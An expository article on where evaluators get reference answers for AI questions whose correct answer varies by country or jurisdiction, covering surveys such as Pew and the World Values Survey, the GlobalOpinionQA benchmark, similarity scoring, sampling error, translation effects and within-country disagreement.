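# Sources of ground truth for AI answers that depend on culture and jurisdiction

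## What a reference answer is and which questions it can settle

Some questions have different correct answers in different places. Leaving a tip can offend a waiter in some countries, and a lease clause may be enforceable only in some jurisdictions. To score an AI model's answer to such a question, an evaluator compares it with a reference answer, which may be a single answer or a spread of answers. Evaluators mostly take reference answers for these questions from opinion surveys, from etiquette guides and local annotators (people who write or label test items), or from statutes and court decisions.

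Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether gambling is morally acceptable, once for Indonesia and once for Australia. Pew Research Center's *In 25 country survey Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens* (2026) reports a 2025 poll in which 89% of adults in Indonesia and 33% in Australia considered gambling morally unacceptable. Another 25% of Australians called it morally acceptable, and 43% did not regard it as a moral issue. If the evaluator uses one answer key for every country, a model that describes opinion in both countries correctly will be marked wrong on Australia if the key is "unacceptable" and on Indonesia if the key is "acceptable or not a moral issue". Majorities in ten of the 25 countries consider gambling unacceptable and majorities in another ten do not, so either key would contradict most people in ten countries.

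The remedy is to ask a conditioned question, which the model must answer for a stated country, group or jurisdiction. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) took questions from international surveys and added a line before each asking how someone from a named country would respond. The test items in *The Culture Within* (2026) concern local norms of behaviour, and the added line states the country where the interaction takes place. The instructions for writing those items also require that the situation and the question not reveal which answer the documented norm supports, because an item does not test knowledge of a country if a reader can guess the answer without knowing which country it is.

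Survey data supply a response distribution, the share of respondents who chose each option. For a question q, a country c and an option o, Durmus and colleagues computed it by simple counting:

P(o | q, c) = (respondents in c who chose o) / (respondents in c who answered q)

The modal answer is the option with the largest share, whether or not that share is a majority. For gambling in Indonesia it is "morally unacceptable", by a wide margin. For Australia it is "not a moral issue", which 43% of Australians chose. Researchers disagree about whether the modal answer or the whole distribution makes the better target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that either target is an estimate, because it comes from a sample and not from everyone in the group.

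A legal question needs a jurisdiction, meaning the territory or court system whose law governs it. This is often a country, but in a federal system it may be a state or province. A country's law can also cover people whom a survey of its public opinion would leave out. South Korea's criminal code, translated into English in Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Criminal Act*, covers crimes committed in South Korea by both nationals and foreigners, including tourists, whose views a survey would not count as South Korean opinion. The date matters too, because under Article 1 the law in effect when a person acted generally decides whether the act was a crime.

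### Four questions in one

Naming the country removes only part of the ambiguity. Someone who asks "Is gambling acceptable in Indonesia?" may want to know what Indonesians think of gambling, whether people there customarily bet at social gatherings, whether the law allows it, or whether it is morally right. These questions of opinion, custom, law and morality each need a different kind of evidence.

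Answering the opinion question requires a survey of a representative sample of the population. An etiquette guide gives one writer's impression, and a handful of annotators is too few to show whether 55% or 85% of a country holds a view. Statutes aren't reliable evidence of opinion either, because legislatures can keep laws that most people dislike and fail to pass laws that most people want.

Custom is harder to determine, and it is easy to confuse with opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should, whether or not they approve of it themselves. The encyclopedia cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that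 only half of other landlords would. So a standard opinion survey, which asks for respondents' own views, cannot supply the reference answer to a custom question. Guides and local annotators can, because they describe what people in a place expect of each other. A survey could too if it asked about those expectations, but the large international surveys mostly ask for personal views.

Legal questions should be settled by the statute and the court decisions that interpret it, not by a poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on whether the law is good. In the version held by the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart, the most important facts are which sources officials, such as judges and administrators, treat as binding. Ordinary people need not share that practice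 or even know of it. On this view, a survey in which most respondents believe that an act is illegal is evidence about their beliefs but does not determine what the law is.

No survey, guide or statute supplies the answer to a moral question in the same direct way, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could.

The differences in wording between these questions can look slight, but they change models' answers considerably. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on short scenarios about a person who witnesses a crime, varying how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the offender, from a stranger to a family member. It asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The median rate of "yes" exceeded 0.9 for every model when the question was what is right. The rate was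 much lower when the question was what people do, and it dropped as the relationship grew closer. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, answered that it is right to report a best friend's burglary and also that people do not report it, which are compatible answers. The study mainly compared the models' own outputs, so it doesn't show that they predict human behaviour well. But it does mean that an evaluator who doesn't specify the kind of question cannot know which question the model has answered.

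### Opinion, custom and law in South Korea

Even within South Korea, the reference answer on gambling can differ widely depending on whether it is drawn from moral opinion, common practice or the law. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 78% of South Korean adults called gambling morally unacceptable. Yet many South Korean families play the card game Go-Stop for money during the holidays. Asia Business Daily's *Is Playing Go-Stop for Fun Among Family Members Subject to Gambling Punishment?* describes games at 100 won a point, with stakes that often rise to 200 or 500 won, as a common sight across the country. According to the same newspaper's *Holiday Goseuteop with Family*, any bet of money on an uncertain outcome is strictly speaking gambling, and Article 246 of the Criminal Act punishes simple gambling with a fine of up to 10 million won, except when it is temporary entertainment. Whether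 a family game qualifies for the exception depends on the circumstances.

| What the user wants to know | Correct answer | How the wrong source misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Do most South Koreans disapprove of gambling? | Yes, 78% call it morally unacceptable | Holiday card games suggest that they do not |
| Is it normal for relatives to play Go-Stop for small stakes at the holidays? | Yes | The 78% suggests that it would shock people |
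| Can the players face a fine? | Not if the game is only temporary entertainment, and the circumstances decide that | The 78% suggests a plain "yes", the custom a plain "no" |

A visitor might ask a model whether it would be odd to join the in-laws in a game at 100 won a point, and the model might reply that it would be quite normal. An evaluator who took the reference answer from the Pew survey would mark that reply wrong, even though it is right about the custom.

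This contrast does not show that anyone is a hypocrite, because Pew's respondents judged gambling in general and many may not have had a family card game in mind. The evidence for the custom is also limited, since it comes from a newspaper's description and not a count of households. Still, neither limitation justifies the evaluator's reliance on the survey in the example. If respondents did not think of Go-Stop as gambling, the survey is an even worse guide to how they treat it.

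Published evaluations mix these kinds of question. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) prompts the model to recall a country's main social norms on a topic, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable in that culture, and give a score between −1 and 1. The evaluators then compared the scores with survey responses. The prompt is about custom, but the surveys measure opinion. The two will often agree, but in a case like that of the landlords, a model could report the norm accurately and score badly for it. The labelling scheme in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) lists local written law as an example of regional "consensus", a category that also includes scientific conclusions and ethical conventions. An annotator following the scheme could label a gambling ban as consensus because the statute exists, even where half the population rejects the ban.

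### Describing a view and endorsing it

A more basic objection to all such references is that a majority can be wrong and a law can be unjust, so neither is a moral standard. The best-known statement of this objection in AI research concerns Delphi, a 2021 model that gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its developers trained it on a large collection of situations paired with crowd workers' judgments. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that an average of people's judgments cannot stand in for ethics, because societies form their ethics through debate and through dissent from accepted views. They also argued that Delphi's developers could not call it merely descriptive, because the output "it's bad" is a judgment about how people ought to act, whatever the intention behind the training data. Some of Delphi's verdicts were not about morality.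 It called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the developers answer by distinguishing a factual report about people ("people think abandoning babies is bad") from an instruction on how to behave ("abandoning babies is bad"). They accept that prevailing norms can endorse harm, citing smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world.

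The distinction is sound, but it does little to defend Delphi, which dropped the words "people think" from its output. It does defend an evaluation that keeps those words. Durmus and colleagues state that they set out to measure whose opinions a model represents, not to prescribe which values it should hold. In one example, they asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among Russians in the survey, about 31% had chosen "unacceptable" and 42.1% "acceptable". The model was wrong about Russians, and readers can accept that correction whatever they think about the ethics of sex outside marriage.

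The same reply applies to law. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." We can know that ancient Athens punished people with ostracism without knowing whether the punishment was justified. Even a bad statute can therefore serve as the reference answer to "is this legal there?" It is the wrong reference only when an evaluator uses it to grade advice about what a person should do.

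### When the user asks what one ought to do

Two people in different countries can both be correct when one says an act is legal and the other says it is not. Whether morality works this way is an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Their main argument starts from disagreements between societies in which neither side seems to have made a factual or logical mistake. If there is no impartial standpoint from which to resolve such a disagreement, they argue, there is no single truth about it.

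Universalists (the encyclopedia calls them objectivists) think that most moral disagreements result from a mistake of fact or logic, often encouraged by prejudice or self-interest. They add that some apparent disagreements come from applying the same value in different circumstances. They also point out that cultures with little else in common share bans on lying, stealing and killing, as well as versions of the Golden Rule. Some philosophers hold a mixed view, relativist about some moral questions and universalist about others.

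Survey figures do not decide this dispute. The gap between 89% and 33% is evidence that Indonesians and Australians disagree about gambling, but a universalist can accept that, and relativists need a further argument to get from disagreement to relative truth. Even if relativism is correct, a poll would not establish which moral answers are right. Many relativists would say that the fundamental standards of a society's moral code determine what is right there, and members of the society can misjudge what those standards imply. People also belong to several groups at once, and the moral codes of a person's religion and nation may conflict on abortion. A survey could supply the right answer only if the moral code is simply whatever most people currently think, and on that version of relativism anyone who dissents from the majority is wrong by definition.

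Developers still have to decide what a model should reply. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes basing systems on values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily safety and the ability to form relationships, without assuming that the whole world agrees. Where values flatly conflict, the paper accepts that the designer is making a moral choice. That seems right, and it means that a developer who takes the most common survey answer as moral guidance is also making one, even if the number looks neutral.

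Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the model's judgments with a reference standard, although reasonable people often disagree about the cases. Only ten check whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept, which is closer to what *Beyond Verdicts* recommends. An evaluator who follows that recommendation can still check the factual claims in a moral answer against a reference. For example, if a model advises a user to gamble in Seoul because most South Koreans see nothing wrong with it, the evaluator can mark the claim about South Koreans as false, even though the advice itself may be open to debate.

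## Building reference answers from the World Values Survey and Pew

Evaluators who need opinion data for many countries usually use the World Values Survey or surveys by Pew Research Center. The World Values Survey is an academic project, begun in 1981, in which national research teams survey their own populations with a shared questionnaire roughly every five years. Pew, a non-partisan American polling organisation, runs shorter surveys more often, in fewer countries. Both publish the share of respondents who chose each option, and evaluators can copy these figures into an answer key. The resulting key depends on the survey's decisions about whom to interview, how to ask and when.

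### How the two surveys collect answers

The World Values Survey's seventh wave aimed to represent adults who had lived in a private household in the country for at least six months, whatever their citizenship or language. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues) describes national samples drawn at random, in one stage or several. The required size was 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants, 1,000 in smaller ones, and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Russia. These are effective sizes, so a team whose design gave less precision per interview had to conduct more interviews. Only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less than the minimum.

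National teams had some freedom within these rules, which affects who counts as "the country". The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* describes a sample of 1,200 that left out Jeju Island because so few South Koreans live there. Russia's team, which had a target of 1,800, included migrants but left out prisons, military settlements and hospitals (*World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia*). New Zealand's team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll (*World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*), so it missed residents who could not vote.

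Most countries used face-to-face interviews. Respondents in Canada and the Netherlands filled in the questionnaire online, and the American team combined web and telephone. The project supplied a master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each team had to translate it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Speakers of smaller languages may have had to answer in a second language or drop out. Teams recorded how likely each person was to enter the sample, and the project uses those probabilities to calculate survey weights. The weights make each respondent count for more or less so that the sample resembles the population.

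Pew's staff write the questions, choose the countries and hire local firms to interview people. For the 2025 survey of moral attitudes, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report 28,333 interviews outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, including South Korea and Italy, and interviewed them in person in ten, including Kenya and India. Australians answered through a mixed-mode panel. In March, Pew asked 3,605 members of its standing online panel in the United States most of the questions. The typical national sample was about 1,000 people, but India's was 3,545.

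The two programmes also differ in how far apart in time their interviews are. Pew tries to do its fieldwork in every country at once, so that a world event doesn't affect the answers from only some of them. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is nominally dated 2017 to 2022, but its final update, in April 2024, added India (surveyed in 2023) and Uzbekistan (2022), according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* puts the wave's total at 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories.

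Wave 8 was still in progress during 2026. In a call for partners, the World Values Survey (2025) reported that the wave had started in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, that 17 more countries were in the field or about to be, and that it hoped to cover more than 80. National investigators must raise the money themselves, which is a large part of why a wave takes years. Indonesia and South Africa have finished their interviews. The Policy Institute at King's announced a £1 million grant for a British round in 2026 in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. In much of Europe, the project shares its fieldwork with the European Values Study, whose *Survey 2026* reports that the first country began only in December 2025, with the others to follow through 2026. National teams also get their data before the public does. So for most countries, the newest World Values Survey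 reference answer still comes from wave 7 and is between three and nine years old.

### From survey table to similarity score

GlobalOpinionQA, built by Durmus and colleagues in 2023, shows most clearly how an evaluator turns such data into a test. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 (86%) from Pew and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Most of the questions concern politics, policy or particular countries and regions, and only a small share concern personal morality.

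For each question and country, the human reference is the distribution of survey responses. To get a comparable distribution from the model, the researchers showed it the question, the lettered options, and the start of a reply that stopped just before the letter. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. This takes one pass through the model, whereas estimating the distribution by counting replies would take hundreds.

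The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the model's distribution P and the country's distribution Q, and let M be their average, option by option:

M(o) = ½ [P(o) + Q(o)]

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(o) log₂ [P(o) / M(o)] + ½ Σ Q(o) log₂ [Q(o) / M(o)]

distance(P, Q) = √JSD(P, Q)

similarity(P, Q) = 1 − distance(P, Q)

Each sum runs over the options, and an option with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. Identical distributions have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. If the model puts all its probability on options that nobody in the country chose, the distance is 1 and the similarity 0. The model's score for a country is the plain average over the n questions:

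S(model, country) = (1/n) Σ similarity(P, Q)

An evaluator should state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, which some statistical software uses by default, the distance cannot exceed about 0.83, and every similarity comes out higher solely because of the choice of base.

### Three ways of asking

Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model in three ways. They first asked the survey questions in their original wording, without naming a country. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but far more lopsided than any population's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

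In the second experiment, the researchers named one of six countries and asked how someone from there would answer. On average, the model's distribution of answers moved towards that country's and became more similar to it than to any other. The third experiment left the country out and changed the language to Russian, Chinese or Turkish. This did not work, and the model's answers in Russian still resembled American and Canadian opinion more than Russian opinion. This last test was weakened because the researchers lacked the surveys' own translations for many questions and had the model translate them. Native speakers rated a sample of 100 highly (between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5), but the wording may have differed from what Russians or Turks had heard from an interviewer.

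Despite the average gain in the second experiment, the model missed badly on some questions. The best-known miss is on the Russian question about sex between unmarried adults, where the model gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and explained that traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity confine sex to marriage. The paper gives the human figure of 42.1% in brackets, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the share of Russians who disapprove, but it is the share who find such sex acceptable. In Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014), which reports interviews from spring 2013, 40% of Russians called it acceptable, 30% unacceptable and 10% not a moral issue, while 15% said that it depends and 4% did not know or refused to answer. Without that last group, the shares add up to 95, so "acceptable" becomes 40/95, or 42.1%, and "unacceptable" becomes 30/95,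 or just under 32%.

The exact match also suggests that, at least for this question, the researchers used Pew's rounded percentages rather than individual responses, although their formula describes a count.

The model left about 26% for the two remaining options, "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". Depending on how it divided that share, we can estimate that its similarity to the Russian distribution was between 0.40 and 0.49. A program that knew nothing about Russia and gave each of the four options 25% would have scored 0.78. On a question with divided opinion, a similarity of 0.7 may therefore be worse than the score of an even spread. Evaluators who report these scores should include the even-spread score beside them.

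Pew's interviewers did not offer the fourth option, "depends on the situation", and recorded it only when a respondent volunteered it. GlobalOpinionQA listed it for the model alongside the other three. When the prompt named no country, the model gave it 67.3%, while only 1% of Americans volunteered it in 2013. Some of that gap surely reflects the model's training to avoid moral verdicts, but some may exist because Pew's respondents were never offered the option.

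These results come from one 2023 model, so they don't show how well current systems know Russian opinion. Yan Tao and colleagues found some of the same pattern in 2024, when they compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with values-survey data. By default, all five leaned towards English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country improved the newer models' match in 71% to 81% of countries and territories, which agrees with the direction of the 2023 result, but it did not help in the rest.

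### Choices that change the reference

Two careful evaluators can start from the same survey and arrive at different reference answers. Weighting is the least visible reason. Suppose a survey reaches 600 city dwellers and 400 villagers in a country where 40% of people live in cities, and that 30% of the city dwellers and 60% of the villagers call divorce wrong. A raw count gives 42%. Weighting each group to its true size gives 48%. The weighted version of the formula replaces the count of people with a sum of their weights w:

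P(o | q, c) = (sum of w for respondents in c who chose o) / (sum of w for respondents in c who answered q)

Durmus and colleagues don't mention survey weights. Pew's published percentages are already weighted, but percentages that an evaluator calculates by counting rows in the respondent-level file are not. A dataset that draws on both can mix weighted and unweighted reference answers.

The answer options leave more room for choice. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which lists the full results of the 2025 survey. "No answer" covers people who did not know or refused to answer.

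| Question and country | Published shares | What the evaluator does | New reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality, India | 59% unacceptable, 14% no answer | Drops "no answer" | 69% unacceptable |
| Abortion, Israel | 40% unacceptable, 26% "depends", 3% no answer | Drops both | 57% unacceptable |
| Abortion, Poland | 32% unacceptable, 30% acceptable, 14% not a moral issue | Merges the last two | Modal answer switches to the merged option, 44% |
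| Gambling, France | 34% not a moral issue, 33% acceptable, 32% unacceptable | Merges the first two | A near three-way tie becomes 66% against 32% |

None of these choices is a mistake in itself. Pew prints the merged total next to the separate options, and that total is the right number for the question "do most French people object to gambling?" But it combines people who judge gambling morally acceptable with people who decline to make a moral judgment by saying that it isn't a moral issue, so merging them is wrong if the question is how the French think about gambling.

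"Don't know" responses need particular care because they can be a finding. One in seven Indians gave no answer about homosexuality, and dropping them hides that reluctance and raises the share who condemn it by ten percentage points. GlobalOpinionQA handles these responses inconsistently. Some of the questions Durmus and colleagues print include "don't know or refused" among the model's options, but others, such as the one on unmarried sex, leave it out. It is safer to keep the category in the stored reference and report separately how a score changes without it.

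Pew also varied the answer options by country. Americans saw "morally wrong" where others saw "morally unacceptable", and the survey did not record "depends" in the United States or Australia. An evaluator who compares Israel's 40% on abortion with America's 47% is therefore comparing answers to slightly different questions, since a quarter of Israelis answered "depends" and Americans did not have that option.

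Pooling surveys from different years, as GlobalOpinionQA does, makes matters worse. Its Russian figure was already ten years old when the paper came out. The samples also changed. Before 2017, the World Values Survey asked for at least 1,000 respondents without reference to effective sample size, according to its description of the combined 1981–2022 file. Guidelines for the first five waves, listed in the IHSN catalogue, allowed quota sampling, in which interviewers fill set numbers of, say, young women and old men without drawing them at random.

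Reference answers can also depend on which release of the survey data is used. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA using release 5.0.0 of wave 7 of the World Values Survey, whose country list omits India and Uzbekistan. The dataset's 353 World Values Survey questions therefore have no reference answers for India, but an evaluator who rebuilt it from the final release would get them.

### How precise the shares are

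A survey of 1,000 people estimates a national share, and the estimate would come out a little differently with another 1,000. For a simple random sample of n people and a true share p, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00025, or 3.1 percentage points either way. Halving it would require a sample of 4,000.

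Real surveys are rarely that simple. Face-to-face survey teams typically pick a number of districts and interview several people in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten spread across the country. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. A design effect of 2, which is plausible for a clustered national sample, reduces 1,000 interviews to an effective 500 and widens the margin to 4.4 points. Weighting also reduces precision. In the example of city dwellers and villagers, the weights alone reduce 1,000 interviews to an effective 857.

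Survey estimates are least precise for small groups. Pew Research Center interviewed 183 American Jews for its question on homosexuality, but reports an effective sample size of 66 and a margin of error of 12.1 points. A reference answer conditioned on that group could be off by more than most of the differences between models that an evaluator hopes to detect. Larger samples would reduce the error, but they are expensive. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that South Africa's wave 8 team interviewed roughly three times as many people as teams in other countries, in order to represent a diverse population with a margin of error below 2 points.

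The margin of error can affect which answer counts as the most common. In France, the three answers on gambling were within two points of each other among 1,006 respondents, so a second sample could easily have put any of them first. Marking a model wrong for naming "acceptable" as the most common answer there would penalize it for chance variation in the sample.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

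Everything so far assumes that a Kenyan and a Swede who both say "morally unacceptable" have answered the same question. Survey researchers have argued over this for decades under the name measurement invariance. The usual test applies to a set of questions that are supposed to reflect one underlying attitude, such as tolerance. It models the answer of person i in country c to each question as

answer = τ(c) + λ(c) × attitude(i) + error

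Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and τ is the answer a person with an attitude of zero would give. The weakest form of invariance requires only that answers to the same questions correlate with each other in each country. A stronger form requires λ to be equal across countries, which lets researchers compare how attitudes relate to things like education. To compare national averages, τ has to be equal as well. If the Turkish word for "justifiable" is a little harsher than the English one, Turkish answers will be lower at every level of tolerance, and Turkey will look less tolerant than it is.

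Response styles, like translation, can shift τ. In some places people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, or to pick the ends of a scale, which inflates or deflates a whole battery of items. GlobalOpinionQA contains many agree-or-disagree items, including one on whether men make better business executives. Social desirability is a separate problem, in which respondents may give the answer they think a stranger or the authorities would like to hear. Interview mode probably affects this, since an online form has no interviewer to impress. Pew Research Center warns against careless comparison across modes because the differences are negligible on some questions and more pronounced on others.

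Critics have repeatedly found that value scales built from the World Values Survey fail the strict test across all the countries it covers. *World Values Survey: the possibilities and limitations*, a review of Russian research on the survey, reports that people in different cultures interpret the same values differently, which limits how far their answers can be compared.

Defenders of the surveys reply that the organisers work against these dangers. The World Values Survey requires several rounds of validation for each translation before fieldwork can start, and Pew supervises interviewers and re-contacts respondents to check the interviewers' work. Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, and Christian Welzel, another of its leaders, also argue that the strict test is the wrong one for national averages. They would judge a national average by whether it relates to other facts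 about countries, such as the strength of their democracy, in the way that theory predicts. The World Values Survey's averages do, even where individuals' answers to the questions correlate with each other differently from country to country. Critics answer that a biased measure can still correlate with democracy, particularly if the bias is greater in poorer or less free countries.

The critics seem to be right on that last point, but the dispute matters less for reference answers than for rankings of countries. Durmus and colleagues used conditioned questions, which ask how someone from a particular country, such as Turkey, would respond to a given survey question. The recorded Turkish answers are the correct reference for that, including any effects of response style. Invariance becomes essential when an evaluator also concludes that a model understands Turkish values or represents Swedes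 better than Kenyans. Durmus and colleagues concede something similar when they caution that nobody designed these surveys to evaluate language models.

Large gaps between countries are less likely to come from how the survey was done. Five per cent of Germans and 93% of Indonesians call homosexuality morally unacceptable, and translation or a habit of agreeing with statements is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Either could explain an eight-point difference on an agree-or-disagree scale, so an evaluator should not build a test around it.

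### How survey answers age

Pew asked about the morality of divorce in 2013 and again in 2025, which gives a rare direct measure of how quickly a reference answer can go out of date. In Kenya, the share who called divorce morally wrong fell from 59% to 30%. In India, it rose from 53% in the winter of 2013–14 to 65%, and Evans and colleagues attribute most of that rise to women. An evaluator still using the old Kenyan figure would penalise a model for correctly answering that most Kenyans do not consider divorce morally wrong.

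Both changes are far outside sampling error. Nigeria's fall from 61% to 55% is less clear, because a six-point difference between two rounds is close to the margin of error for clustered samples of about 1,000. Disapproval of divorce fell in half of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed both times. An evaluator therefore has no general rate of change to apply to an old figure and, as India shows, can't even assume a direction. If opinion moved steadily, which two rounds can't establish, Kenya's moved about 2.4 points a year and passed the original margin of error in little more than a year, while India's took about three years.

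Answers about contraception in India shifted more drastically, and the most common answer changed. In the earlier round, 59% of Indians called it acceptable and 22% unacceptable; in 2025, 24% called it acceptable and 48% unacceptable. If non-answers are excluded from both rounds, a model that perfectly reproduced the earlier distribution, including "depends", would have a similarity of 0.67 to the 2025 distribution. That is slightly worse than the 0.70 it would get by giving each option 25%. Because the swing is so large, an evaluator should also check for changes in sampling or translation before concluding that Indian opinion reversed.

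A change in survey method can easily look like a change in opinion. In Italy, the share who called gambling unacceptable rose from 33% in 2013 to 71% in 2025, but Pew switched its Italian interviews from face-to-face to telephone between the two rounds. A 38-point rise would be a remarkably large effect for a change of mode, and Italians may well have turned against gambling, but we can't determine from the two figures how much of the rise reflects opinion. The same problem affects comparisons over time for the United States, Australia, Greece and Poland, where Pew also changed its mode. Pew lists no such change for Kenya or India.

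Many old reference answers cannot be checked against newer data. Pew's earlier round covered 40 countries and territories, but its 2025 survey left out 18 of them, including Russia, China and Egypt. The 2025 questionnaire also dropped the question about sex between unmarried adults and added questions about marijuana and pornography. Pew's 2025 survey therefore cannot update the Russian reference answer behind GlobalOpinionQA's best-known example, because it covered neither the country nor the question. An evaluator can keep the item by asking how Russians answered in 2013, since neither survey round shows how they would answer now.

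## Measuring how far people in one country disagree

An answer key with one entry per country works best when most people in each country give the same answer, but on survey questions they often don't. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of responses that went to the most popular option in 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, the 2023 collection of Pew and World Values Survey questions. In 16,334 pairs (56.8%), no option drew more than 60% of responses.

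The 60% cutoff is a convention. A 55% cutoff would lower the share of pairs below it to 46.3%, and a 65% cutoff would raise the share to 66.0%. Wu and colleagues describe the pairs below 60% as having no clear majority, which is slightly too strong, since an option with 58% has a majority. At most 46.3% of pairs lack a majority altogether, because that is the share below 55%.

The count also depends on how finely the questionnaire divides the answers. If 45% of a country strongly agree with a statement and 40% somewhat agree, the pair counts as divided, although 85% of people agree. So 56.8% is a good estimate of how often no single option describes a country, but it overstates how often people there disagree in substance.

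### Predicting the spread from demographic groups

Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model could reproduce that spread without seeing any survey answers. For each question and country, they divided the population by age and gender, and had the model choose which of education, religion and ethnicity to add. Each group's approximate size came from public statistics. The model then wrote a short persona for each group and one to three different views that such a person might hold. A second model answered the survey question from each viewpoint, and the researchers averaged the results into one distribution for the country.

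This worked better than naming the country alone. Across four small open-weight models, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the real distribution was between 0.267 and 0.287, compared with 0.322 to 0.418 for the plain country prompt. Most of the gain came from writing several views per group, because people of the same age, sex and religion disagree too.

A model can predict a country's total correctly and still be wrong about the groups inside it, so the researchers used individual survey records to reconstruct the real answers of 724,395 groups, 79% of those they had modelled. On this subset, the average distance between one model's predictions and the real answers was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for groups. Assuming base-2 logarithms, a model would get a distance of 0.211 by predicting a 74–26 split on a question that divides people evenly, and 0.267 by predicting roughly 80–20.

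Some of the group error is sampling noise in the reference survey. There were about 32 groups for each question and country, so a survey of 1,000 people averages around 30 people per group. But the group predictions themselves also seem weak. The method came closest to the national figures when every group counted equally, whereas accurate predictions should come closest when groups are weighted by population. Wu and colleagues also found that the larger groups had larger errors. They warn against using the output in place of a survey, and an evaluator should not use it as a reference answer.

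### Whether the country is the right unit

If people in a country disagree this much, perhaps "Indonesia" or "Australia" is the wrong thing to condition a question on. The best-known evidence for that view comes from Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, who pooled 558 studies of cultural values. The studies used a framework by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede with four dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (roughly, competition over care) and discomfort with uncertainty. The analysis rests on a standard identity:

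total variance = average variance within countries + variance of the country averages

Between 79% and 84% of the variance lay within countries rather than between them, depending on the dimension. Occupation, with seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in attitudes to power, while age and gender accounted for very little.

The 80% describes variation among sample averages, though people often cite it as if it described individuals. Each data point is the average of one study's sample, so "within China" means, for example, the difference between a sample of Chinese students and a sample of Chinese managers. Individuals vary more than averages do, so the within-country share for individuals is probably higher. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained 1% to 7% of the variance in survey responses.

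Other features of the data have the opposite effect. To get enough studies per unit, the researchers merged the Arab countries into one region and the former Soviet republics into another, which counts some differences between countries as differences within one unit. The 32 units also mix surveys from different decades. The respondents averaged 28.9 years of age and 14.1 years of education, so they are far from a national cross-section. Hofstede's dimensions also concern work more than divorce or God. Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best grouping for language and customs.

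Data from the World Values Survey seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of real respondents who differed in exactly one attribute, such as women aged 18 to 24 in two countries, or women and men of that age in the same country. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.478 for groups that differed in country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. A randomly chosen country comparison showed a larger difference than a randomly chosen education comparison about 82% of the time.

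These groups could be as small as 11 people, and two samples of 11 will differ noticeably by chance. That inflates all five figures, so chance probably doesn't explain why country comes first. Translation and response styles may explain some of country's lead, because they differ much more between countries than between men and women in the same country. Jian and colleagues did not test religion, ethnicity or region, which are the factors most likely to rival country.

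Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose 30% of people say "yes" in one country and 70% in another of equal size. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance within each country is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the variance of the two averages is 0.04, for a total of 0.25. Country therefore accounts for 16% of the variance, and 84% lies within countries, even though the countries are 40 points apart. If men in both countries say "yes" ten points more often than women, gender accounts for 1% of it.

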